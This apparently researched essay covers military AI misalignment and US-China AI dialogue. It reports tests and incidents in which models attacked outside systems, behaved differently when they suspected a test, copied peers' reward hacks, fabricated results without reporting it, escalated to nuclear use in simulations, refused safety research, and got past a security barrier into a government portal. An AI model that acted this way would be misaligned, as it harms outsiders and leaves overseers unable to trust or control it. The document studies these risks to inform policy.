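GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model might have attacked if the attack had been easier. Opus 5.5's zero is hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognizing a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful when it believes its surroundings are real, because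 in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that motivated reasoning can make misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch, because the model's written reasoning appears to justify what it does.

Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training, for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found four cases, not counting the British incident, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems. In all four, Claude was working on a hacking exercise that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

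The rate of four in 481 million is a poor estimate of the risk in a weapon, because in most of those records the model probably had no reason to attack an outsider and no way to do it. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 had a reason and a way, and it misbehaved in about one run in five.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues report more reassuring results in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested four earlier models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to take part in that research. Refusal is much safer than sabotage, but a weapon that refused orders would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

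### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests of one model at a time can miss what happens when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

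In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams whose members could see each other's code and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second to 2. But once the automated check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

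Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This matters for any army that wants AI agents to check each other. Requiring two people to agree works because their decisions are at least partly independent. To illustrate with Vaid's percentages, if each of two agents would approve a forbidden target 4% of the time and they decide independently, both approve it 0.16% of the time. If the second agent sees the first one's approval and copies it 94% of the time, both approve it almost 3.8% of the time, more than 20 times as often. Hiding the first agent's decision from the second would help, although two copies of one model may still make the same choice. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent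 Safety Incidents*, warns that misalignment may be correlated across copies. If it is, a dozen drones with the same planner could all go wrong at the same time.

The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid gave the large networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

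Agents can also start cheating without anyone planting the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, and the proof checker accepted the result. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques.

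Agents may also hide failures from the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested agents based on 11 models on tasks they could not complete as instructed. The agents typically guessed results, switched to other sources or fabricated files, and did not report it. Changing their instructions helped only a little. A commander who asks an AI planner how many launchers it has destroyed could get a guessed or fabricated number, so he needs evidence that the planner didn't produce.

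### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most experiments in a military setting measure how readily models escalate a conflict, not whether they disobey. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), each of five models separately controlled all eight countries in a turn-based simulation. All five showed some escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

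GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen action more extreme. Gemini deliberately chose it once.

These models were playing heads of government, so they did not disobey any order by using nuclear weapons. The games are better evidence about the advice a leader might get from AI than about misalignment. They are relevant to misalignment only if a real government would not approve of the models' choices, which seems likely for most of those choices.

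In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked four American and four Chinese models to recommend a course of action in each, repeating every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how cautious its advice will be.

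The answers were also unstable. All five answers to a question matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, so an army that asked once would learn little about what the model would recommend next time. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike when they were advising North Korea. The scenarios have no correct answers, so this may or may not be bad advice. Unlike real advisers, the models also had to choose from a fixed list.

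Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations that come closer to disobedience, in which agents launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

### From tests to weapons in service

None of these experiments involved a weapon in service, and little is public about which models armed forces have put into their weapons or how those models behave. The risk probably varies a great deal between models. An agent that plans for hours, operates other software and reports on its own success has much more room to pursue an aim of its own than a vision model that only labels vehicles, which has hardly any.

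The conditions of the British test are unusual for a commercial model, which normally runs with its safeguards on, but much closer to what a military hacking agent would need. Such an agent would have to work without those safeguards, reach outside networks and keep trying when a target resists. Armies also hold frequent exercises, some as realistic as they can make them. An AI planner that tends to classify its targets as simulated could therefore misclassify real ones in the middle of a war.

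Armies have defences that don't depend on a model's aims, such as limits on the networks an agent can reach and a release code kept on separate hardware. The UK AI Security Institute has tightened its test environment since July, on the principle that the environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. But these barriers protect least when an agent's job is to break into other people's systems.

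### When both states would suffer

A misaligned system may harm both its owner and its owner's rival. Suppose a Chinese AI agent has orders to enter one foreign military network and, to get there, puts malicious code into a software package that banks and hospitals use in both China and the United States. Neither government wanted this, and both have to repair the damage. An agent that attacked a third country's systems could also start a crisis that neither government wanted. In the earlier formula, *s* and *h* are both high, so the two governments' interests coincide more closely here than for most accidents.

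Rivals' interests don't always coincide. In a war, an army would be glad if its enemy's AI planner wasted drones on fuel trucks, and it might rather study that weakness than reveal it. The shared interest is strongest when a failure does damage beyond the battlefield or could start a war.

The recipient also has to believe the danger is real. The evidence on misalignment may be even less persuasive in Beijing than Hecker's first warnings about nuclear terrorism, because most of the models tested are American. A Chinese officer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI have a training problem and that his own suppliers do not.

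He would probably take a failure in his own system more seriously. Jensen and colleagues have published all their scenarios, so a Chinese laboratory can already run them on a military model without telling anyone the results. Publishing the scenarios may not be enough, since officers whose careers depend on a system have little reason to look for its faults.

### No proven remedy

The helper's biggest problem is that it has no proven remedy to offer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that would do 300 units of harm to each state. The helper explains a method for preventing such failures, which has the same drawbacks for each state as the concept in the earlier table. If the method removes 30% of the risk, the helper gains 1.4 units and the recipient 1.1. If it removes only 5%, the helper loses 0.1 and the recipient 0.4, even though both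 believe in the danger and would suffer equally from it.

Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but that may be partly because they can recognize tests. Even if the improvement is real, an American official could not promise that the same training would work on a Chinese AI planner.

### Whether alignment help strengthens a rival

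Methods that succeed in making a model reliably do what its commander wants also make it a better weapon. For example, the better scoring that would stop the planner from hunting fuel trucks would also train it to find missile launchers. An army that trusts its AI more may use it more widely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, is a standard example from civilian AI of a safety technique that also improves performance.

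Methods that make a model more cautious can weaken the military that uses it, so a recipient might object to them. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost every match against the other two. A Chinese general who read this could suspect that American advice on restraint was meant to make his AI planner lose. The recipient therefore has more to fear from methods that make a model hold back, whereas the helper has more to fear from sharing methods that make a model obey its commander.

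### What rivals could study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the risks of joint research in four areas. It distinguishes two risks to a state's lead: cooperation may advance dangerous AI everywhere, and it may help one rival in particular.

| Area | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site; a hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
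| Protocols | Shared definitions of an incident, standards for protecting model weights | One side steers the standards to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and testing software | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluation | Methods for testing models | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities also make it more useful |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to claims one side has already made. Developing the verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw make a backdoor harder to hide.

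These areas do the least to address misalignment. An American inspector who confirmed how much computing power China used to train a planner would learn nothing about what the planner will pursue. Formal verification could in principle prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, but existing methods cannot handle language models or agents that work with people.

Evaluation is more relevant, and for misalignment it may be less risky than the general ranking implies. The most sensitive tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A test like Vaid's, of whether an agent reports a faulty check, reveals no military secrets and teaches the model little of military use. Each state could also run such tests on its own models, without giving a rival access to them. The paper similarly finds little danger in joint work on evaluating the systems that supervise AI, rather than the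 AI itself.

One drawback of sharing tests is that developers can train their models to pass them. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest that this could even be useful for safety tests, if it led developers to make their models safer. That is too hopeful for models that recognize tests and behave differently in them. Rivals might do better to share the method for building test scenarios but keep the scenarios private.

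The paper examines the risks of cooperation but not its specific benefits. Its authors all work at Western institutions, so it is a better guide to a helper's concerns than to a Chinese recipient's.

The British inquiry shows a practical way to investigate a failure together. A few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the full records of the July test, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details redacted. The two organizations discussed their findings but published separate reports. They had the advantage of working in allied countries, and Anthropic had already been publicly embarrassed by its model's behavior. Rivals could start with a failure in a civilian system, so neither side would have to share a weapon's records.

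## What governments and militaries say they want

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which could include failures in civilian systems. The agreement is the most practical result of three years of official statements on AI.

Statements by governments and militaries are weak evidence of their motives, because a leader can promise human control over AI without changing any weapons. But each side's wording, and what neither side offers, give some idea of which dangers worry them.

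### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI after a summit in San Francisco in 2023, according to a Chinese state television report, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and how to govern it. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022.

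In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 of them signed a non-binding declaration. It affirms human responsibility for AI weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Press reports listed unexpected AI behaviour, autonomous weapons and misuse by non-state groups as topics. These topics relate to misalignment, accidents and theft, but the leaders announced only that their governments would hold talks.

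In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

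Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

A session of the dialogue was also due that month, but neither government seems to have published an outcome by early December. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the session as scheduled on 24 November. Officials may have met privately, postponed the session or treated the leaders' meeting as a substitute.

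### The chatbot and the cargo ship

A near miss may have helped bring about the September agreement. CNN reported that month that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a merchant ship's cargo, and the chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear material. American forces prepared to board the ship but called off the operation after an officer re-examined the report and discovered that it had been written with the help of AI.

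Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blogger's account of the CNN story, adds that the ship was Chinese, that the report described it as carrying weapon components to Iran, and that aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The blogger suspects the story prompted the talks, because CNN published it two days before Bessent and He met. Neither government has confirmed a connection, and officials must have been preparing for Xi's visit long before that.

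Whatever role the case played in the talks, it shows how an accident can give a rival a reason to help. The error began in an American office, but Chinese sailors would have faced the boarding party. China would therefore benefit if American analysts checked their chatbots' work more carefully. The United States would benefit too, because it did not want to board an innocent ship and risk a confrontation with China.

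### Two accounts of the same agreements

The official accounts of September's agreement differ even on what to call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the American term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability, so a literal reader of the American text could conclude that the dialogue doesn't cover a drone's targeting model.

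The two governments' accounts also differ in smaller ways. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange "in November".

The Chinese readout of the September meeting, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), also said that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent misuse of the technology. The American passages Lonergan quotes cover only the dialogue and the incident channel.

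In November, the American side described the more specific commitment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account doesn't mention military operations.

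The Chinese text of Xi's remark uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so he may have had foreign sabotage in mind as well as accidents. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump also proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which suggests he was thinking partly about trade.

Xi may have accepted the military commitment in private, with his government choosing not to publicize it. Or Bessent may have overstated a general remark, since he was presenting it on television as one of the trip's major achievements. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

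### What "human control" would prevent

The understanding would not stop a colonel who orders his drones to attack during a ceasefire, because it requires only that a human be involved. Preventing his attack requires a rule about which humans may give the order, and a lock to enforce it. None of the public statements from Lima to Shenzhen includes such a rule or lock.

"Human control" could also mean protecting against misalignment, but involving a person may not provide much protection. If an officer approves the misaligned planner's list of fuel trucks without looking at the pictures, the drones still burn the trucks. The officer needs enough time and independent information to notice the problem. In the cargo ship case, several people acted on the chatbot's mistake before one of them caught it.

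Bessent first said the understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the same interview he referred only to "major" operations. The broad version is hard to reconcile with American policy, which allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further human input, unless launching the weapon counts as involvement. The narrow version might not cover a single drone strike on a border post, even though such a strike could start a war.

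The nuclear commitment made in Lima is easier to apply because it concerns one decision that very few people can make. But it does not limit how much AI may contribute to the warnings and advice those people receive, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system falsely reported an attack would still have kept control of the decision.

### Dangers discussed and help offered

The table sorts the statements by the dangers they address and the technical help they offer. The middle column is partly a matter of judgment, because most statements are only a sentence or two long.

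| Statement | Dangers it addresses | Technical help |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | An AI system starting a nuclear war through error or misalignment | None |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (US and China did not sign) | Accidents, unclear chains of command | General principles for testing and training |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Misalignment, accidents and misuse, according to press reports | None, only an agreement to talk |
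| Incident channel, September 2026 | Depends on what counts as an incident | Warnings, but no methods |
| Military memorandum, planned in September 2026 | Crises of any cause | Communication only |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Accidents and misalignment | An expected exchange of testing practices |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military action that no human decided on | None |

Only Bessent's speech comes close to an offer of technical help between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to share methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep people in command. The quoted phrase seems to describe commercial models, since armies do not release models to customers. Any help with weapons would probably come under keeping people in command, and might consist of advice on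 when an officer must review an AI system's recommendation.

Theft gets the least attention in these statements. None includes an offer to help protect model weights from theft, though the Chinese call to prevent misuse is related. Such an offer would be awkward while American agencies are accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

The two governments don't discuss locks on weapons in public either. Their silence is only weak evidence that China doesn't want them. China's weapons scientists privately asked for coded locks on nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but Coll's account of the request did not appear until 2001. The two governments could be discussing a similar request about AI now without mentioning it in a summit readout.

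### How the incident channel might work

Accounts of the channel's progress conflict. In late September, Huxiu's blogger described it as still a concept, with no Chinese official clearly responsible. About a week later, Chinese state television quoted Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying he understood it was already operating. Public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

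The governments also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, predicted that the November session would begin with this question. It called for the two sides to define severe loss of control and agree on deadlines for reporting it and on what happens if one side fails to report.

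The number of alerts would depend heavily on the definition. Huxiu cites a British research group that counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026. If every case required an alert, the channel would carry about ten a day, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. If only one in a hundred was serious enough, there would be about three a month. A government that could set the threshold by itself would also control how much it had to admit, which may be why the blogger expects China to insist on equal terms.

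A government cannot report an incident it doesn't know about. CCTV News reports that in June 2026 a security barrier blocked an OpenAI agent that was looking for Australian medical data. The agent then found its own way into a government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the American government could have gone almost three months without warning China, even with a perfect hotline.

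An alert is also only useful if the other side believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network, and that Chinese officials think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the United States to send an alert after 90% of accidents, and to send a false one after 30% of attacks as cover. When an alert arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to

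0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If the United States would send false alerts after 90% of attacks too, an alert would leave the probability at 50%. The United States could make its alerts more credible by attaching hard-to-fake evidence, such as the agent's records, but these might reveal how the agent works.

Once a channel exists, the lack of an alert is also evidence of an attack. Under the first set of numbers, the probability of an accident falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, if no alert arrives. Chinese officials would then be fairly confident that the United States had attacked them, even if the cause was an accident that US officials hadn't discovered yet. The channel could therefore make some crises worse unless both governments find out quickly about failures at their own companies and military units.

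It is unclear whether a military accident would go through this channel. Bessent and He are economic officials, while the planned memorandum on crisis communications is between the armed forces. A stray military drone might be a matter for either channel or both, and it would be better to settle which before a crisis.

### The party and its army

China's public position on military AI emphasizes relations between states. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation", damage to mutual trust and the escalation of conflicts. These are mostly fears about accidents and unreliable machines, and they match American concerns fairly closely.

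She says China also considers AI a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party. The Chinese army serves the Communist Party, so the party needs to know who controls the army's AI, not only that a human does. If AI let a general act with fewer officers, the party would have fewer chances to learn of a plot. A model that had picked up foreign political values in training might also worry the party, even if it never malfunctioned.

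Neither problem would directly affect foreign governments much unless it led to a struggle over nuclear weapons. Chinese diplomats also have little reason to advertise doubts about the army's loyalty in a paper for foreign readers. Public statements therefore probably understate how much China's leaders care about use control. The private requests for nuclear locks are better evidence, because the scientists who made them admitted something embarrassing about their own army.

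Chinese state media are more willing to discuss American failures. The CCTV report covers the chatbot and the cargo ship, the break-in at the Australian portal, and another OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. Such coverage may reflect real concern about AI that escapes control, but it also makes a rival look careless. It reveals very little about whether the Chinese army has had similar trouble with its own systems.

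China also says it wants more countries involved in governing AI. In late September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the new channel reflected the American preference for narrow arrangements. Sputnik's Chinese service reports that spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. A large forum would suit general principles well, but neither country would want to discuss the flaws in its weapons there.

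### Whether the talks are worthwhile

Sceptics can point out that the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in 2024, but their leaders had to agree again in May 2026 to hold official talks. Lonergan acknowledges that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and would not restrain either country's development of AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

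The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a government with this view would help make Chinese military AI work better.

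Supporters reply that the talks can be useful without ending the rivalry. Lonergan compares the new arrangements to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that gave each side a clearer view of the other and reduced the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while still pointing missiles at each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that contact between working-level officials and between the militaries could make relations more durable.

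The hotline is a better precedent for warnings than for technical help. It let leaders explain themselves without revealing anything about their weapons, and a short alert about an AI incident does the same. Advice on testing a weapon or designing a lock requires more trust, and it raises the readiness problem that a hotline avoids.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a more ambitious argument in the CCTV report. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted it, and says no country wants AI to take over. This is a good reason to expect cooperation on misalignment if both governments believe the danger is real. But each may think only the other's systems will escape control. It would then ask for warnings but see no need for help.

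Tabletop exercises can test that belief to some extent, because players must choose a response to a specific failure instead of agreeing to a principle. In RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, players act as senior American officials who must respond to an AI system that has escaped control. If they decided to call Beijing, that would be modest evidence that American officials would want to cooperate, but it wouldn't show whether Chinese officials would answer or believe them. A game with officials from both countries would be more informative, though each side might play cautiously to avoid revealing its real plans.

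The sceptics have the stronger case that the statements prove little, since neither government has yet given up anything to make them. Their case against holding the talks is weaker, because an alert channel requires little of either government and could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. The governments could show they are more serious by naming the offices that will answer an alert, or by reporting a failure in a military system before the other side discovers it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
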